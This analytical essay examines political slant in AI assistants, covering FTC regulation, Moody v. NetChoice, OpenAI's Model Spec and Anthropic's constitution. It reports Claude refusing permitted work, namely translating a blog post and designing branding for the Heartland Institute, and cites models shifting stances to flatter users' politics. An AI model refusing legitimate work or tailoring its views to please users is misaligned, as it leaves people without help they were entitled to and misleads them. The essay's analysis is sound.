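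Szóka and colleagues argue that the slogans are too vague to be promises. American law tolerates puffery, meaning boasts that no sensible customer takes literally, and nobody can measure whether Grok is a "truth-seeking AI companion". Encyclopedias made far stronger promises, such as the *Encyclopedia Americana*'s 1922 claim to be free of political or religious bias "of any kind", which the FTC never tried to enforce. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the precedents the FTC cites involved checkable facts, such as whether a company had charged a fee it promised not to charge.

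They are right about the slogans, but companies also make more specific claims. TechFreedom describes a case about a diabetes book in which the court would not judge the book's medical theories. It let the FTC pursue two statements in the advertising: that the method had nothing to do with changing your diet, although part of it was about diet, and that science had proved it could reverse the disease in 28 days. A regulator could treat AI companies the same way. If a provider told customers that it gave its assistant no instructions about abortion, but its system prompt contained some, the regulator could show that the claim was false without taking a position on abortion.

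The FTC also has little evidence for what it thinks consumers expect. It notes that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace this to an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked facts that mattered, and reply that the others may have been busy or lazy. Trust would also explain the figure, but the figure doesn't show what people trust the assistant to do. A survey of whether users think providers build political aims into their products would be more direct evidence, but the FTC cites none.

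In separate comments published by TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) makes the related objection that the FTC's account of implied promises departs from the agency's established policy on deception. He still finds merit in parts of the proposal, including its distinction between deliberate steering and technical error and its concession that disclosure can change what consumers expect.

### Who judges the steering

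Public Knowledge and its partners argue that companies have no undistorted model to return to, because turning a trained model into a useful assistant means choosing which answers to reward, and every such choice involves values. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that reads medical scans, where doctors can establish the right diagnosis, but say it has no clear meaning for a language model's behaviour as a whole.

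This argument is persuasive against any demand for a model without values. It is weaker against the disclosure test, because a company can report what it told its graders without claiming that a neutral alternative existed. But a provider makes thousands of these choices, and a complete list would inform almost nobody. The provider has to select the choices that would surprise users, which again raises the FTC's question about what people expect.

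Cato asks how the FTC would tell a mistake from a manipulation, and gives an example. After the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model on safety grounds, Anthropic re-released it with filters that send questions on certain dangerous topics to a less capable model. Cato thinks this would look deceptive under the proposal, since those users get worse answers than they expect. Whether it is deceptive seems to depend on whether Anthropic tells them. Anthropic could easily display a short, factual notice such as "a different model answered this question".

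A more serious worry is that the FTC would favour the opinions of whoever appoints its members. In its examples, the FTC already treats equity as an aim that corrupts an answer. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power against models whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC about the burden of state laws in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), but says that policing algorithmic speech would open a "Pandora's Box". Cato notes that the FTC made a similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple News about its selection of stories.

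The FTC could influence companies without bringing a case. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, about the threats from Missouri's attorney general in 2025, argues that such campaigns work, and cites Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political speech after politicians complained. If a provider softened its answers about equity to avoid conflict with the FTC and hid this from users, it would be secretly changing its outputs under political pressure, which is the conduct that the FTC's own warning about public pressure describes.

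### Factual notices and forced confessions

The critics also object to the proposed remedy, a notice saying that a system is not designed to give the best answer. American courts let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product, but generally not to state contested opinions. Szóka and colleagues argue that the notice would be a contested opinion. A company that steers its model usually believes that the steering makes the answers better. The ACLU (2026), the civil-liberties organisation, adds that because the FTC does not define how prominent a notice must be, the agency would have wide discretion over companies whose editorial choices it disliked.

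Public Knowledge and its partners suggest requiring companies to disclose facts instead. Companies could publish their system prompts, which already exist, so no one would have to write an admission. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some degree of openness about system prompts. They also favour model cards, which are standardised summaries a little like nutrition labels, and would consider requiring companies to publish test results once researchers have better tests.

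A factual notice is better for users than a confession. The student can make other plans after reading "this assistant doesn't write persuasive essays on abortion law", but a warning that "this system may prioritise other objectives" could mean almost anything. Published system prompts, however, would reveal nothing about instructions to graders or about a separate model that rewrites requests.

### Editorial freedom

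Much of this opposition relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, partly because legislators thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority treated a platform's selection of posts as its own speech, so Texas could not justify its law as a way to correct the mix of opinions. The majority wrote that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance".

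The ACLU applies this to AI companies. It regards OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of editorial decisions about what ChatGPT should write, and therefore as protected expression. It does not extend the protection to every use of a model. Using a system to sort job applicants is part of a hiring decision, which the law can regulate as conduct, so a company that breaks discrimination law this way can't claim editorial freedom as a defense.

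The Supreme Court has not decided whether an assistant's replies have the same protection as a platform's choice of posts. In *Moody*, Justice Alito doubted that an algorithm's decisions are as expressive as a human's when even its programmers don't understand them. An article in Lawfare responds that people create the programs and can guide their output through training data, fine-tuning and safeguards. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues instead that the outputs of modern generative AI are not best understood as anyone's protected speech. The case for protection is stronger for a written rule that a company deliberately adopted than for a slant it never noticed.

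The FTC would presumably answer *Moody* by saying that it only wants companies to keep their word. It faced a similar request in 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn.org asked it to investigate Fox News for using the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, refused, saying there was no way to assess the complaint "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". Szóka and colleagues think the same reasoning defeats the new proposal, since a regulator can't enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective.

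Public Knowledge and its partners ask readers to imagine a rule requiring newspapers with an undisclosed ideological aim to carry a permanent disclaimer that satisfies the government. Most people would find that outrageous. The comparison is a good reason to keep the FTC away from political content, but it does not make concealment acceptable. Newspaper readers know that editors have opinions and can compare front pages, while the student sees one private answer and cannot know what a different instruction would have produced.

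Providers also can't use *Moody* to show that they don't impose a viewpoint, because the freedom it recognises covers partisan rules as well as even-handed ones. A company that wins such a case has established that the government must not interfere with its choices, usually by arguing that those choices express something.

### Neutral for customers, editorial in court

That argument is awkward for companies that tell their customers something else. According to Cato, xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in a suit that began in April 2026. xAI told the court that it had trained its model to seek what it defines as "objective truth", which Cato treats as an editorial choice that the First Amendment protects. xAI advertises Grok as a companion that seeks the truth and gives "unfiltered answers".

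The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A newspaper can adopt impartiality as its editorial policy and still have to decide what impartiality requires on a given day. But the advertising omits that somebody at the company decided what would count as truth. The word "unfiltered" in effect tells customers not to look for anyone's judgement, even though the legal argument depends on someone having exercised it.

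A provider could easily give both audiences the same account. It could say that it tries to be even-handed, that its staff decide what this means, and that anyone can read the rules they wrote. This account is less appealing than "truth-seeking", but the provider could also comfortably give it in court. OpenAI has come close by publicly acknowledging that its idea of helpful and safe behaviour rests on value-laden decisions.

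### OpenAI's rule about mentioning instructions

Most users don't read published rules, so the reply itself is usually the best place for a notice. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to acknowledge a rule from OpenAI or an operator when it substantially affects an answer and the user might not realise that. In one example, an operator has told the assistant always to argue for animal testing, and a user asks whether the practice is cruel. The sample reply begins with a note that the assistant has instructions to give only one side of the debate.

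The rule has several exceptions. The model need not mention a constraint if the instruction forbids it, or if mentioning it would reveal confidential information, get in the way of a neutral point of view, or sound preachy. Some of these are sensible, since users don't generally want a notice each time the assistant is told to be brief. An operator may also have a good reason to stop rivals from copying a prompt that took months to write.

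The exception for instructions that forbid disclosure is much harder to defend for political content, because whoever introduces a slant can also order the assistant to keep quiet about it. OpenAI's rule against lying gives users some protection, since an assistant asked directly about its instructions should decline to reveal them rather than deny that they exist. But a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. OpenAI could narrow the exception by letting operators keep the wording of a prompt secret while requiring the assistant to admit that it is arguing one side.

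### Whether disclosure cures imposition

If a provider honestly announces a limit, it no longer deceives the user, but it may still impose a viewpoint. That depends on whether the provider favours one answer and whether the user chose that. Two possible rules for a general assistant show how one problem can occur without the other.

| Rule | If the provider announces it | If the provider hides it |
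|---|---|---|
| No persuasive essays on abortion law, for either side | A scope decision | Deceptive, but favours neither side |
| No essays for stricter abortion law | Honest, but still favours one side | Deceptive, and favours one side |

When a company announces its assistant's slant, users can choose that slant knowingly. Gab tells people that it built Arya on Christian and conservative values, and someone who picks Arya for that reason has chosen its perspective, much as the student chose a one-sided essay. The same slant would be an imposition on an employee whose company provides only Arya, even with a prominent notice. So disclosure removes the imposition only for people who can act on it by changing the settings or using something else.

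Even people who could leave may stay and be influenced. The Hoover Institution describes an experiment in which slanted models changed some participants' minds on certain issues. People with above-average interest in or knowledge of how language models work seemed less likely to change their views. The researchers had not told participants about the slant, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of notices. It fits the earlier finding that people can know about a model's bias and still move towards it.

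A notice also reaches only the person using the assistant. If the student publishes the weakened essay, its readers will judge the case for stricter law by that version and won't know that a company held the argument back.

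## Whether users can override the limits or go elsewhere

Imposing an opinion on people takes more than influencing them. A newspaper columnist tries to influence her readers, but few people would say she imposes her opinions on them, because they chose to read the paper and can stop. A slanted assistant comes closest to imposing a viewpoint when the slant changes what people think, they can't turn it off, and they have no good alternative.

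### Whether slanted assistants change opinions

Several large experiments suggest that assistants can change opinions when somebody sets them up to. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* reports that the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference, while the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. These are changes in stated preference, so they don't mean 4% or 10% of voters switched sides.

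*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had less effect. The methods that worked best also tended to make the model's claims less accurate. An assistant's influence on people therefore depends considerably on training choices, which the provider makes and users can't inspect.

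In both experiments the researchers told the models to persuade, which is much cruder than the slant a provider might leave in a general assistant. Fisher and colleagues cite a smaller experiment with a more realistic design, *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). In it, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a liberal, a conservative or an unaltered model while they formed opinions on little-known issues, such as a 1900 wildlife law, and divided a city's budget. People tended to move towards the model's side, even when they belonged to the other party. The unfamiliar issues probably made this easier, because people can resist persuasion better on a subject they have argued about for years, such as abortion.

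*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as standardised tests and the death penalty. Some of them had an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences and always leaned one way. Their own opinions moved towards the assistant's, and most of them didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. Neither warning some participants about the slant beforehand nor telling others afterwards made a measurable difference to the shift.

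A warning therefore seems to do little to protect people who read it and keep writing. The student with the slanted abortion essay might end up somewhat less convinced of her own position, even though she only wanted help with the wording.

None of this research measures the effect of years of daily use. That effect could accumulate, or it could fade as people get used to an assistant's habits.

### One essay and five levels of authority

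Whether a user can turn off a slant depends on where the slant comes from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody, short of OpenAI rewriting the Spec |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | OpenAI only |
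| Developer | The operator, with some defaults from the Spec | The operator |
| User | The user, with some defaults from the Spec | Users and operators, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Users and operators, even by implication |

Root and system rules are the hard rules. Much of the rest is defaults, meaning behaviour that holds until somebody asks for something else.

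Suppose the student types "Write a 500-word essay arguing that abortion law should be stricter" into ChatGPT. The lowest level of guidelines covers matters like tone, and she can override these without mentioning them. In OpenAI's example, a user gets some swearing because they asked for a realistic pirate. Similarly, if the student mentioned a school debate, she would presumably get something that sounds like a speech.

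The objectivity rule is one level up, among the user-level defaults. By default, the essay would cover both sides, but her request explicitly names a side. That overrides the default, so she should get a one-sided essay. If she had only mentioned that she volunteers for an anti-abortion group and then asked whether the law should be stricter, the default would still hold and she should get both sides. OpenAI explains that such defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. This is close to the definition of viewpoint imposition, which depends entirely on whether the user chose the slant. The models also break this rule. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 shifted its position on abortion to suit users who had only revealed their politics in small talk.

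The student might instead use a homework app that runs on OpenAI's model, where the developer has written "Help with grammar only; do not write essays." Developer instructions outrank hers, so rewording the request won't get her an essay. Pasting in a teacher's assignment sheet doesn't help either, because quoted text has no authority of its own. If she tells the assistant to follow the sheet, the sheet gains only as much authority as she has.

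An operator can also change the objectivity default and have the assistant argue for looser laws with every user. The operator can adjust this setting, but for the student it is in effect a hard rule. OpenAI's phrase "users and developers can override" obscures this difference, because the developer's choice takes precedence when the two disagree.

At the system level, OpenAI can vary its rules by product or by the user's age, and it adds safeguards for users under 18. It could in principle use a system message to make ChatGPT favor one side on abortion, but that would break its promise to protect objectivity in its own products. OpenAI encourages operators to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to.

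Root rules would affect the essay only if it did something like urge readers to attack a named clinic. In that case, no instruction from the student, the operator or a system message could get the model to write it. OpenAI describes these rules as mostly prohibitions on things like catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaking the law, and says the model should do nothing if two of them conflict.

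On paper, a ChatGPT user can use one sentence to switch off most of what a critic might call a political slant. That is a strong point in OpenAI's favour, but it depends on the user knowing to ask. The student already knows which side she wants, but someone who asks a general question and gets a lopsided answer has no reason to ask for objectivity, since the answer looks complete. OpenAI also acknowledges that even operators may not know about its system messages.

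### What changed in October 2026

The reorganised Spec keeps this structure. Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found that only explicit instructions can still override user-level principles, and that context can still override guidelines. The commitments about ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls red-line principles, are also unchanged.

When OpenAI explains the purpose of its root rules, which nobody can override, it now puts more emphasis on preventing the model from exposing private information and breaking applicable laws, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse. The change could also affect political speech, depending on whose law applies. If a country bans insults to its king and the model treats that ban as binding, the ban becomes a viewpoint rule that nobody can override. The earlier Spec had the same weakness, since it also listed breaking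 the law among the things root rules prevent.

OpenAI has also added guidance on how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what people want. Most of the detailed style rules are gone, and style adapts to the user. But the model still shouldn't infer from this context that somebody wants a political perspective. This boundary is hard to state exactly, and the models may not keep to it reliably. For example, they have to take into account that the student is a busy volunteer who likes short answers, while ignoring what she volunteers for.

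### What operators and users can change in Claude

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution arranges control over Claude in a similar way. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further within what the operator allows. A short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, applies to everyone. Claude is reticent about its own political opinions only by default, so an operator running a debating app could have it argue for one side.

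Anthropic gives users more than OpenAI does in one respect. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator has instructed and even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI lets an operator forbid the model from mentioning a constraint.

Users have less control over Claude in another respect. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh each case and lets it openly decline work it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would. Users have no setting to turn off such a refusal. They can argue or explain, but they can't look up which rule to override, because there may not be one.

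### The argument from competition

People usually defend a slanted product by saying that nobody has to use it. A reader who dislikes one newspaper can buy another, and nobody calls the first paper oppressive. OpenAI uses a similar argument to justify the freedom it gives operators, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market".

Users can often avoid an operator's limits by going elsewhere. If a homework app won't write essays, the student can open ChatGPT, and OpenAI notes that its own consumer products are always available to anyone who wants a more transparent experience. But competition can't be relied on to remove a restriction when the people it affects don't choose the product. Schools and employers buy assistants for other people, and a school may well prefer the app that refuses to write essays, in which case competition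 would reward the restriction.

The argument is also about operators, and it is weaker when applied to the provider, because many products run on a few models. If the provider has trained a slant into the model, a student who leaves one writing app for another may find the same slant there. To avoid it, she would have to know which model each app uses, and app makers don't always advertise this.

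Competition among providers may not make assistants more balanced. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. A company will probably refuse less if refusals drive customers away, but it also has a reason to flatter customers if they leave when contradicted.

### Neutrality across many providers

Fisher and colleagues turn the competition argument into their eighth technique, which they call neutrality through diversity. No single assistant has to be neutral. Instead, enough differently slanted assistants exist that people can compare them or pick one that suits them. They trace the idea to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose 1919 opinion in *Abrams v. United States* is the source of the "marketplace of ideas", and write it as

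Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k

where M₁ to Mₙ are the available systems, x is a request and k is a threshold. In words, the answers to the same question have to differ from one another by more than some set amount.

The formula counts systems rather than users, so a market could pass easily even if one assistant had 95% of the audience and the only disagreement came from four tiny rivals. It also measures how far apart the assistants' views are, so two assistants at opposite extremes produce a large variance even though they leave out everyone in between.

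Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the diverse market they describe did not yet exist in 2025, when most models leaned liberal. They add that economic barriers may keep some perspectives out, contradictory answers may confuse people, and a wide choice of systems will probably include some that spread misinformation. A user who can escape one company's politics can usually escape its safety rules in the same way. In their tests, GPT-4o refused all 30 highly harmful political questions, while Llama 3.3 answered 30% of them and DeepSeek's R1 answered 83%.

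Their most important condition is that users know each system's slant, which they say is not common practice. They suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings, for example into economic and social questions, and list likely sources, such as the training data and the makeup of the teams that built and tested the model. Different countries would need different labels. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label, which matters because a company that writes its own has a strong incentive to describe its model as centrist.

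Even with good labels available, people would need a reason to look at them, and most people in the writing-assistant experiments didn't notice the slant.

### Whether the refusals overlap

The value of an alternative also depends on whether it refuses the same requests. Suppose three providers each refuse 20% of political requests. If their refusals are independent, all three will refuse 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of requests. If they all refuse the same requests, the figure is 20%. Most studies publish individual refusal rates, which can't distinguish these cases because they are the same in both. Researchers would need to compare the assistants' responses to each request and report how often at least one helped.

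Existing results are mixed on whether a user refused by one assistant can get help from another. In early 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt asked chatbots for posts against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments. Every chatbot they tested refused, so a user with that request could not have switched to another of them. The Oversight Board's March 2026 study is more encouraging because two of the models it tested refused none of the flyers and poems, and a user who just needs a flyer needs only one assistant that will write it. The models Timoneda tested also differed widely in how often they would take a position on abortion.

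Users may find slant harder to escape than refusals. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned the same way. A conservative who switched from one model to another would often have found the same slant in a milder form.

### Models that anyone can run

Users can escape a company's limits more completely with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't add a system prompt to that copy, change it or withdraw it. Other people can also retrain the model and publish the result, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-5.5. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

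An open-weight model still comes with whatever its developer trained into it. Gemma, an open-weight model, never took a position on abortion in Timoneda's audit. Retraining replaces one company's choices with another's, and most people will never do it themselves. They will use a copy hosted by a business that adds its own instructions. The main benefit for ordinary users is probably indirect, because a provider has to be a little more careful about what it refuses if a free alternative will do it.

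In *I'm sorry, Dave*, Hansson (2026), a Danish programmer and businessman, uses a refusal he received from Claude to argue for open weights. He had asked Claude to translate one of his blog posts into Italian. Claude declined on the grounds that the post dehumanised an ethnic group by putting Roma people alongside wolves, with deportation and shooting as parallel solutions. An Italian reader had already tried and got the same reaction. Hansson then asked Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, what happened in China in 1989, and it gave a direct account of the Tiananmen Square killings.

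One question to one Chinese model is weak evidence, and Hansson points out that answers vary between attempts. His objection to Claude's refusal to translate his post is stronger. Translating a text isn't endorsing it, and the Italian reader wanted to know what the post said, perhaps in order to disagree with it. Claude offered to translate his other posts, so it refused because of this post's content, not because of who wrote it. Going elsewhere was easy, since many other programs translate Italian and Hansson doesn't normally use Claude for that.

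### The Heartland complaint

A complaint from June 2026 is harder to classify. It involves the Heartland Institute, a free-market group in Chicago. According to PBS's *In Shift, Key Climate Denialist Group Heartland Institute Pivots to Policy*, the group is best known for promoting the idea that climate science is up for debate, and since 2008 it has held conferences for people who contest that science. Donald Kendal, who directs one of Heartland's centres, wrote in a Blaze Media column that a colleague had been using Claude to design a website for the group's climate conferences. Kendal said Claude refused when the colleague asked for ways to make Heartland's branding more prominent.

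Kendal quotes the refusal but not the conversation before it, and his column includes no response from Anthropic. The discussion below therefore accepts a complainant's account without verification. In the reply, Claude described Heartland as known for promoting climate change denial and said that better branding would have the effect of "making climate misinformation more polished and persuasive". It offered to help if it had misread the situation or if the site had a different purpose.

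Claude seems to have refused to help with a message, and to have relied on the customer's reputation to work out what that message would be. The type of task wasn't the problem, since Claude designs websites for all sorts of people and, by Kendal's account, had already been working on this one. It also wasn't being asked to make a particular claim, because a larger logo doesn't assert anything about the climate. The reply does begin with who Heartland is, but Claude offered to help with a site that had a different purpose. This suggests that it objected to what Heartland would say on this site, and might have designed the group a page about taxes.

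The bakery in the Ashers case also refused a message, but its owners had seen the slogan, while Claude was guessing at what a conference would contain. The guess may well have been accurate, but this is still a much broader kind of refusal, because almost any service to an advocacy group, from fixing a typo to booking the caterers, makes its message a little more effective.

A few requests, each sent many times in new conversations, would help to separate the explanations:

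- Ask for the same branding on a Heartland site about tax policy. A refusal would suggest that Claude objects to the customer.
- Ask for the same branding for an unknown group that holds a conference disputing climate science. A refusal would suggest that it objects to the message.
- Ask on behalf of a group that greatly exaggerates what climate science predicts. If Claude helps, then its concern about misinformation applies to only one side.
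- Repeat the original request. If Claude usually helps, Kendal's colleague was unlucky, and the case says little about Anthropic's policy.

Whether the refusal imposed a viewpoint also depends on which question Heartland is disputing. The evidence that people are warming the climate is very strong, so an assistant that refuses to write the opposite as fact is not taking sides on an open question. What governments should do about warming is an open question, and the PBS headline describes the group as moving towards policy. A conference could easily include both false claims about the science and legitimate arguments about policy. By withholding design work from the whole event, Claude would have hindered both.

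OpenAI's approval of the tobacco business plan suggests the opposite, because such a plan helps sell cigarettes more than a logo helps spread a theory about the climate.

Heartland couldn't do much to override the refusal. Claude had invited a clarification, but an honest one would have confirmed the purpose Claude objected to. Heartland could probably have gone elsewhere easily, since plenty of human designers and other assistants can enlarge a logo, and Kendal doesn't say that any of them refused.

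Kendal argues that users won't always be able to go elsewhere. He asks readers to imagine early power companies deciding which newspapers and churches could have electricity. The comparison overstates the present case, because a town usually had only one power company, and that company didn't help write the newspapers. A closer comparison is a designer who turns down a client, which people generally accept. But a designer's scruples affect only one studio, while a disposition trained into Claude affects every conversation where a similar request comes up, including those in other companies' products. The closer AI comes to being basic infrastructure, as OpenAI expects, the less a provider can defend its limits by pointing out that customers can go elsewhere.
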